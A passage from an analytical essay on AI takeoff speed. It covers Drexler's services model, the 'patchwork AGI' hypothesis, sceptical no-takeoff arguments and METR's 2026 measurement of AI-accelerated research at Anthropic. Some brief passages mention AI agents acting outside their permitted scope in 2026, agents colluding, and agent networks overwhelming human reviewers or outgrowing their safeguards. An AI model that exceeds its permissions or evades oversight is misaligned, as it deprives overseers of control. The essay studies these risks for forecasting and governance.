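Barnett still expected some specialisation, because large general models are expensive to run. A translation service could use a smaller, cheaper model, while a system doing the work of a chief executive might need as much generality as possible. His critique also doesn't undermine the definition of a service, which concerns what a system does and allows one model to provide many services. But Drexler had also expected services as different as translation, aircraft design and military strategy to run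 on substantially distinct systems, and this was largely wrong for the underlying models.

### Drexler's reassessment in 2023

Drexler reviewed his report the same year. He thought its abstract account of how people develop and organise AI fitted reality quite well, even though he had not anticipated anything like language models. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but general models had made specialisation easier because developers could adapt them with instructions or a little further training.

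Some developments encouraged him. Language models had learned a great deal about the world from text, with little or no need to act in it. They could also predict what people would approve of, which he had hoped AI would learn to do. A system that at least tries to serve people could use such predictions to reject a plan they would find monstrous.

Others made him more worried. A model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a ruthless schemer, even if it has no goals of its own. Drexler had argued in 2019 that putting general ability into one agent would make it much more complex to build. He now accepted that language models weakened this argument significantly but not decisively. General agents seemed closer than he had thought, and he expected that they would probably be developed even though services had made them less valuable.

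He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more useful or safer than an equally capable system of task-focused agents. He expected the most versatile services to interpret people's intentions and coordinate other models, until they did much the same work as a well-behaved general agent. Users might find the two hard to tell apart, but developers could inspect and replace the parts of the service-based system separately. He expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, power-seeking or malicious people.

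### Patchwork AGI

Drexler expected very capable services to come before AGI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, similarly argues that general ability may first appear in a group of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone. The paper calls this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis and cites Drexler's model as a precedent.

In their example, four agents produce a financial report. One coordinates the job, a second searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse trends. The coordinator then combines the results. This shows how agents can divide a job, but one agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code might do all of it. A better test would compare the group's performance with that of a single agent that has the same tools and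 computing budget.

The economic argument is stronger. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to produce many specialised agents and systems that send each task to a suitable one. AI agents may also cooperate more easily than people, because they can exchange information very quickly and one coordinator can communicate with every member of a large group. They may be copies of the same model, which would reduce conflict between them. By Drexler's reasoning, that similarity would also make collusion easier.

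In the hospital example, developers assemble the system and test it before use. A patchwork could form without anyone planning it, as agents from different companies find one another and trade skills through shared communication standards. Even if each company had tested its own agent, nobody would have tested the whole system. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies the same gap between verifying individual agents and assuring the safety of the system they form.

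A patchwork of agents could develop gradually as the agents gain skills, or suddenly if somebody introduces a much better coordinator. In the sudden case, most of the necessary abilities would already exist before the coordinator arrived. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse, but if common standards bring the cost close to zero, the network could grow faster than its safeguards.

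There might be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI arrives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems in a wide enough range of fields that none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. People could also be part of a patchwork. If the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow or physical tasks, the group would still count as AGI in a weaker sense.

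Like Drexler, Tomašev and colleagues think a system of many parts could be easier to govern than a single mind, because overseers can regulate the exchanges between agents. They propose controlled markets with verified identities, activity records and automatic halts when something abnormal happens. But they acknowledge that safety checks could put careful agents at a competitive disadvantage, and that a capable system might overwhelm human reviewers with requests. If reviewers are overwhelmed, Drexler's expectation that people will keep control by choosing among options could also fail.

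The hypothesis remains a forecast about large future networks. The case for it rested partly on individual systems being uneven in ability and unable to sustain long tasks. In late 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks, measured by how long the tasks take people. By May 2026, METR put one model's horizon at 16 hours or more. The more a single system can do, the less likely a group of systems is to reach general ability first, though groups may still be cheaper.

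### What products built from many agents show

Some current products work partly as Drexler described. A coordinating agent breaks up a request and passes the parts to other agents, which have their own tools and instructions. Tomašev and colleagues add that the software around a model often specialises it for one field, which sometimes makes it perform worse in others.

But specialised services are often built on a general model. A coding agent and a research agent may run on the same model, with different tools and instructions. Drexler expected optimisation to remove abilities a task didn't need, as it does with race cars and buses. A general model keeps many of those abilities, so the limits on its behaviour depend more on its instructions, permissions and surrounding controls. These limits can fail, as they did in 2026 when AI agents acted outside their permitted scope.

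## No takeoff

A forecast of no takeoff can mean three different things:

- **Plateau:** AI stops becoming more capable, because developers run out of something they need or their methods reach a limit.
- **Steady progress:** AI keeps improving, but automating AI research doesn't make progress accelerate.
- **Slow diffusion:** AI becomes far more capable, but the world changes only as fast as it did with electricity or the internet.

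Each of these claims can be wrong while the others are right. A model that solved problems no earlier model could solve would be evidence against a plateau, but weak evidence about acceleration and almost no evidence about how quickly hospitals will reorganise their work.

Cotra describes people who think AGI will merely keep economic growth in the richest countries at 2% a year for a while longer, or perhaps raise it to 2.5%. Output doubles in 35 years at 2% growth and in 28 years at 2.5%.

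### Why capability might stop rising

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and the supply is finite. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Models can generate more text, but a model that learns only from its own output has no independent way to find its mistakes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that training without any outside signal makes systems worse.

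The shortage matters less where a computer can check the answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only three hours of playing against itself, according to *Lab vs. Life*, a post from Second Thoughts. The rules of chess supplied the outside signal, and software tests and proof checkers can do the same for much of programming and mathematics, but there is no equivalent for running a hospital.

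Money could also run short. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Suppose the largest run costs $1 billion today, its computing power grows fivefold a year, and the price of computing halves every two years. It would then cost $156 billion in four years and almost $2 trillion in six. Investment was still high in early 2026, when Sarma and colleagues put the annual spending of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion. Data centres also need power stations and grid connections, which take years to build. But a shortage of money or power would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it, because researchers could still find better algorithms.

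Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence. According to Sarma and colleagues, he argues that they lack sensory experience, the ability to plan, and a "world model", an internal representation of how the world works. He proposes systems that would learn abstract patterns by observing the world instead of predicting the next piece of text. His argument doesn't rule out reaching human-level AI by such other methods. In 2024, he said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

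In a stronger version of this argument, current systems can't even invent the method that would replace them. People would then have to invent it, and automated research couldn't start a takeoff until they did.

Capability could also level off without hitting any particular obstacle. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) considers a system whose gains halve with each generation. If its intelligence starts at 1 and the first improvement adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and the system can improve forever without reaching 2.

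Results reported in early 2026 contradict claims that AI progress had already stalled. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, OpenAI's o1 model scored about 8% and Google's later Gemini 3 Pro scored 37%, according to Sarma and colleagues. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles designed so that memorised answers don't help. It's unclear how much of that score reflects better abstract reasoning rather than methods suited to this particular test.

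Neither result rules out a later plateau, and self-contained puzzles are weak evidence about LeCun's doubts. Sarma and colleagues suggest a stricter test of whether systems from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle new kinds of task, reason about causes and solve long problems. Success would make the case for a plateau much weaker, and continued failure despite far more computing power would make it stronger.

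### Thorstad's case against accelerating growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. But he doubts that its intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he doesn't think past acceleration is enough. For example, a 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

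Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. The number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of drug research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because the remaining problems are harder. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort has to double every 13 years just to maintain the pace of progress, and automation might only supply that extra effort.

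But ideas can get harder to find without preventing acceleration, as one of Thorstad's own examples shows. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, so steady progress required about 18 times as much research, or a little over four doublings of effort. If chip capacity doubled every two years, as Moore's law says, it doubled about 21 times in that period. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of capacity, and a feedback loop needs only more than one to accelerate. Building chip factories would make this loop slow, and chip capacity isn't intelligence. Still, the sceptic's argument works only if ideas get harder to find fast enough to push r below 1.

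Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time were eliminated and the rest stayed the same, the program would run only ten times as fast. Hardware has its own bottlenecks, including mines, factories, energy and the size of atoms. These are good reasons to doubt a thousandfold acceleration overnight, but a tenfold acceleration would still be dramatic, and later discoveries might speed up the remaining tenth.

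Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

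The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale used to measure it, and intelligence has no agreed scale.

Thorstad is more convincing when he criticises specific arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that a more intelligent designer will always be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one comparison from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show what would happen after many rounds of self-improvement.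 He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

This shows that some well-known arguments for an explosion are too weak, but it doesn't rule out acceleration. Thorstad says that weaker claims about AI and economic growth deserve serious consideration, and much of his case is therefore compatible with a slow takeoff.

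### The persistent-bottleneck position

Sarma and colleagues describe, without endorsing, the view that superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI fully automates research. Algorithms might get much harder to improve, or research might have to wait for hardware, data or theoretical insights that AI can't easily speed up. Under this view there would be no dramatic acceleration, whereas Christiano expects one that happens gradually.

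Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen proposed a similar idea, the "complexity brake", in which each advance makes the next problem harder. If difficulty grew faster than the AI's abilities, even exponentially improving AI might make only ordinary progress.

Another possible bottleneck is "research taste", the ability to recognise which problems are worth working on. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* argues that current systems lack it, although it is one of the abilities most likely to drive a takeoff. If people still had to choose the problems, their judgement could limit the pace of research even if AI did everything else. The survey also notes that AI could have a large impact under human direction without runaway acceleration.

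Critics reply that very capable AI could find ways around apparent bottlenecks, for instance by learning more from each experiment. Refuting the view that bottlenecks will persist would require progress to stay well above its earlier trend as AI took over more of the research. A rising share of automated work wouldn't be enough, because the extra automation might only be compensating for harder problems.

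### AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay called "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, and they count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say the effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly.

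*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from the laboratory to the wider world into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. The examples come from a presentation of the same name by Narayanan.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Language models | The need for feedback from real use, and knowledge that firms keep secret or never write down |
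| Application in products | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable outside the laboratory |
| Early adoption by individuals | People making simple apps with AI | Learning when and how to use the product |
| Adaptation by organisations and society | Extreme personalisation | Changing jobs, institutions, laws and habits |

Test scores can make the early stages look easier than they are. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge, which language models are good at recalling, and is a poor measure of the ability to practise law. The software company Epic's sepsis detection tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

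Invention also depends on later stages, such as deployment. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve because developers had to put each version on real roads to collect data for the next. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many other uses of AI to develop in the same way. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy can require experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

Some skeptics of takeoff don't think recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system and it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, American air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, even though better technology exists and the harm from delay is obvious. AI can also speed up work without producing much social benefit. If lawyers on both sides of a case use it to write more documents, the main result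 may be more reading for both sides.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can greatly outperform people at most real-world tasks. They predicted that it wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, so much of an election depends on chance that skilled forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. *Lab vs. Life* replies that AI might have a large effect without superhuman insight, by doing human-level work much faster and on a far larger scale.

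Their forecast is partly a recommendation, because they expect people to keep supervising AI and want regulators to make sure of it. A society that gave AI systems much more freedom could change faster, but with greater risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a disappointing new model shouldn't make anyone more confident in the slow-diffusion thesis, and that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone less confident. Evidence against the thesis would therefore have to come mostly from outside the laboratory, for example if whole industries reorganised around AI within a year or two. In a debate with Cotra, Narayanan said it would also count against his view if developers gave AI a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting an effective legal complaint, mostly through work in a laboratory. He and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

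### Adoption and output so far

People have adopted AI quickly. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of American employees use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. It says the internet took about five years to become as widely used as AI became in two. At one elite college, 80% of students were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) suggests this was partly because it was free and worked on devices they already owned.

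But these figures include occasional users as well as heavy ones. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

Effects on the wider economy have been harder to find. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the Danish labour market that found minimal impact through early 2024. That was little more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the research doesn't cover the effects of later systems.

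How much AI helps individual workers depends heavily on the task. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 completed more tasks and did them better than those without it when the tasks were within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse when they weren't. A firm therefore has to learn where AI helps before it can gain much from it.

Thorstad's bottleneck argument may help explain why a large gain on one task can add little to total output, even in software, which developers can distribute almost instantly. Suppose coding is a third of the work of producing a program, and AI makes it three times as fast but leaves the rest unchanged. Developers would finish only about 29% more programs in the same time, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and test the product. Users would also have no more time to try the additional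 programs.

People's impressions of their own productivity are a poor guide to how much AI helps. In a METR experiment, experienced programmers worked on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without early-2025 AI tools. They were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19% is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

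### Does a slow start mean a small effect?

Electricity also spread through American factories long before it transformed them. According to *The Installation Trap*, a newsletter post by janbeger, electric motors supplied 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and 53% in 1919, but productivity growth hardly changed in those twenty years. It rose to 5.3% a year in the following decade, after manufacturers had reorganised their factories around the new motors. Economists call this pattern a "productivity J-curve", because firms pay for new equipment, training and reorganisation before they see the benefits.

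Weak economic effects today therefore don't rule out large effects later. But electricity is a poor precedent for a takeoff, because even 5.3% annual productivity growth across the whole world economy would leave output growth far below the 30% a year in Barnett's definition. If AI follows electricity's path, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. The most important difference may be that very capable AI could help with its own adoption, for instance by learning how a firm works, connecting itself to the firm's software and training the staff. *Lab vs. Life* adds that cautious firms might lose out to start-ups built around AI, or to competitors in countries with fewer rules.

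Better product design can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption within weeks. A small example is OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day, a figure Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence of slow diffusion. Use of the models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use one.

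Other barriers, such as the testing and approval of new drugs, would be harder to remove. Software and online services would probably change much faster than medicine or construction. Industries that AI transformed quickly could still depend on slower ones for power, buildings and equipment.

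## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

Firms' slow adoption of AI is poor evidence about how fast AI improves inside the companies that build it. Until late 2026, most of the evidence about that came from the companies themselves. The nonprofit METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because it was using AI to do the research.

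### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to a summary reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the information METR's staff could see included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers, surveys of how much AI helped each team, code output, spending on AI agents and past gains in the efficiency of algorithms. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and could redact anything non-public from the published version.

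METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. A single test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, but a combined score can keep rising as harder tests are added. Anthropic includes internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from Epoch AI, the research group that built the original index.

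Anthropic's best scores had risen roughly linearly, at 13.6 points a year by the company's calculation in spring 2026. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement spans a wider range than the statistical interval. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caveat that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" work, where success is harder to define.

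### How firm is the doubling?

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR raises the possibility that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, which could explain the drop. Some of the apparent acceleration would then be Anthropic catching up with the industry.

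Epoch's public index partly supports this reading. The best score from any developer rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the best released models across the industry improved only slightly faster than the trend.

But released models lag behind the best ones inside the companies, which outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the document Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that aren't yet public.

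The 13.6-point trend also rested on only eight models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the trend line, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7 came out later but scored lower, only one point above the line. An analyst would have judged the pace very differently depending on which of the two models they looked at.

The estimate could also be too low. METR lists signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and evidence that the AECI has at times understated growth in real-world effects. A single slope fitted to a whole year also averages the slower early months with the faster recent ones, so if progress was still accelerating in October, its pace then was higher than the average.

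### Compute and the 80% estimate

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's models have improved partly because each generation used more compute. But if training compute kept growing at its old rate, it could explain only the old rate of progress, and something else must have caused the acceleration.

Before the assessment, METR's staff did not expect to find much acceleration. Ideas get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on compute, so they reasoned that some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to produce a clear speedup. AI labour is an obvious candidate, but better data, new hires or a few good research ideas could also have contributed.

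Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra progress, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, and other causes would have added the remaining 0.2. METR thinks those other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

There is less published evidence for this share than for the acceleration. METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace, but staff impressions are hard to interpret. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them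 and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

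### From more code to faster research

Anthropic's figures on code output offer a partial check. In the second quarter of 2026, its developers merged about eight times as much code per person as they had before coding agents. The Decoder reports that Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much faster research would be if the figure were right, though not all of his colleagues accept his assumptions.

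His calculation has two steps. The first converts code into the output of a researcher:

researcher output = (code output)^β

Here β is the share of working time that researchers used to spend coding. With β = 0.5 and eight times as much code, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that AI helps only with coding.

The second step allows for compute. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

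pace of research = (researcher output)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

If researchers produce 2.8 times as much but compute stays the same, research moves only about 1.8 times as fast. The last row of the table is Kwa's result, and the earlier rows come from applying his formulas to the code figures for the two previous quarters.

| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Implied researcher output | Implied pace of research |
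|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

The table fits METR's view that AI explained less of the acceleration in late 2025 than a year later. The final 1.8 also matches METR's estimate of a doubling, with 80% of it due to AI. This match is partly luck, because METR's estimate is for October and uses different data, and nobody has measured the exponents in Kwa's formulas well.

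An eightfold rise in code implies almost the same gain in research output under quite different assumptions about how coding relates to other research work. If the two strongly depend on each other, researchers will move their time to the other work once AI writes code quickly, so coding must have become at least 23 times as fast for total code to rise eightfold. The time they save raises their output to about 2.8 times its earlier level. If more code can largely replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding. A roughly fourfold speed-up is then enough to produce the same code, and their output rises about threefold.

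The value of the code matters more. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a given task when they could use AI, although the estimate was very imprecise. After correcting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, Kwa estimates that researchers' output rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write code they would not have written by hand, such as a display of how a project's tasks depend on one another. His central estimate is a factor of 2.5, which would make research about 1.7 times as fast.

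The second step is more controversial. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview raised their output fourfold. Anthropic argued that doubling its overall progress would take an output gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this, and expects that 40 times as much output from staff would far more than double progress. Under Greenblatt's rule, a 40-fold gain in output would make progress about 7.6 times as fast, and a fourfold gain would slightly more than double it.

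This disagreement makes productivity surveys hard to use even if the answers are honest. If the 12-fold gain from the Slack polls is accurate, research goes 3.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule but only 1.6 times as fast under Anthropic's assumption. If the doubling METR measured came entirely from greater staff output, Greenblatt's rule would imply that output rose 3.5-fold, less than a third of the gain the staff reported.

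### Why a rising share of automated work need not mean faster progress

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, the company said this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

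It is hard to infer how much AI speeds up research from the share of projects it leads. For example, a laboratory might have 100 projects, all led by people. AI agents then become cheap enough to run another 35 small projects that nobody would otherwise have pursued. AI now leads 26% of the projects, but the original 100 advance no faster than before. If the 35 new projects produce little of value, overall progress hardly changes.

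Thorstad's bottleneck argument applies even when AI takes over existing work. If AI did a quarter of a project's steps instantly and the rest took as long as before, progress would be only a third faster.

The remaining work also seems the hardest to automate. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that large gaps remained when Claude had to use judgement to choose goals, in both engineering and research. Five months later, staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR's view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. If the index rose from 26% to 60% because AI had taken over routine experiments, that would be much less significant than a rise to 40% because AI had started choosing which experiments to run.

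### Anthropic's changing assessments

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had reached the top scores on most of the relevant tests. METR's original review (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

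In April, Anthropic wrote in the technical document for Mythos Preview that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace. In August, it told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

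The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a warning line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Cotra, who works at METR but described this as her own reading, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

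Some of these documents estimate how much AI speeds up research and others estimate how fast test scores rise for any reason, so they don't form a consistent series. A threshold of exactly two is also hard to apply when the plausible range is 1.3 to 3.

### Tasks that outgrow the tests

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons* discusses a more recent doubling time of 3.5 months, at which the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

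Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, the lowest value METR considered likely for Mythos Preview. A working month, about 167 hours, is a little over three doublings away. AI would reach that horizon in spring 2027 at one doubling every 3.5 months, or in early 2028 at the older pace.

The shorter doubling time isn't good evidence of recursive self-improvement, though. The change appears in METR's data in 2024, and METR found that even the AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. AI assistance can hardly have been the main reason the pace doubled, and other causes could double it again.

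*METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI will master METR's and Epoch's tests without being AGI, the rapid growth will slow considerably in 2026 or 2027, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s.

The first possibility is becoming harder to rule out, because METR is running short of tasks that are long enough. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If models finish nearly every task in a test, the score levels off whether they are improving slowly or very fast. New tasks that take people months would help, but measuring how long people take to do them is slow and expensive.

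### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

A large automated workforce can cause a burst of progress whether r, the returns to research, is above or below 1, so a doubled pace doesn't show which it is.

Growing inputs make the two cases even harder to tell apart. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule multiplies research input by about 1.6 annually. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI would have to multiply researchers' productivity by about 2.5 every year to provide the same increase. In the table of code output, productivity rises faster than that, from 1.6 to 2.8 times the old level in half a year. But growing compute also helped to produce the models behind this rise, so we can't tell from the table whether the gains would have continued without it.

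Cunningham and colleagues, whose model combines the software loop with the loops through investment, concluded in September 2026 that the loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR's report two months later is consistent with this. It shows that AI was probably adding a lot to progress at one company, but the company's resources were also growing, and the report doesn't show that progress would accelerate if those resources stayed fixed.

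METR looked for limits in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence that any would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it isn't confident in that assessment. Whether the bottlenecks hold is one of the main disagreements between people who expect a takeoff and people who don't, but Anthropic redacted much of the analysis.

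### How forecasts moved

In February 2026, Kwa published a simple forecasting model, which METR summarises as predicting that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A measured doubling therefore surprised even people who follow the subject closely.

The AI Futures Project responded with an extra forecast, labelled Q3.5, between its usual quarterly ones. Zvi writes that the team's timelines "have shrunk dramatically". The project distinguishes the superhuman AI researcher of *AI 2027* from a "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar jobs. The time between the two is a measure of takeoff speed. Zvi expects it to be short, since the researcher could build the more general system.

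Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%. Unless developers act to slow down, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also criticises people who changed their minds sharply because of METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months. He thinks many of them were correcting an old mistake.

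The new forecasts add little evidence because most of them respond to the same report on the same company. Five forecasters who shorten their timelines after reading it haven't made five independent observations. They could all have to lengthen their timelines again if Anthropic's next few models fell back towards the old trend.

### What the scenarios predict for 2027 and 2028

The most useful new measurement would cover how fast several developers are making progress, including on unreleased models, and how fast each one's compute and staff are growing. If progress kept speeding up while compute and staff grew no faster than before, that would be evidence that AI was driving the acceleration. Test scores on messy tasks would show whether the gains extend beyond work that computers can grade.

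The table starts from METR's estimate of about twice the old pace in October 2026. The table's numbers are rough illustrations, not forecasts from the literature. CAIS includes no prediction about speed. The three kinds of no takeoff have separate rows because their predictions differ so much.

| Scenario | Pace of AI progress | How developers and systems compare | Effects outside the laboratory |
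|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Rises from 2 to 10 times or more within about a year, mostly without extra chips | One developer's unreleased models pull far ahead of everyone else's | Few until very late |
| Slow takeoff | Keeps rising, perhaps to 3 or 4 times by late 2028, with chips often limiting it | Several developers stay within months of one another | Revenue, investment and productivity growth climb before AI fully automates research |
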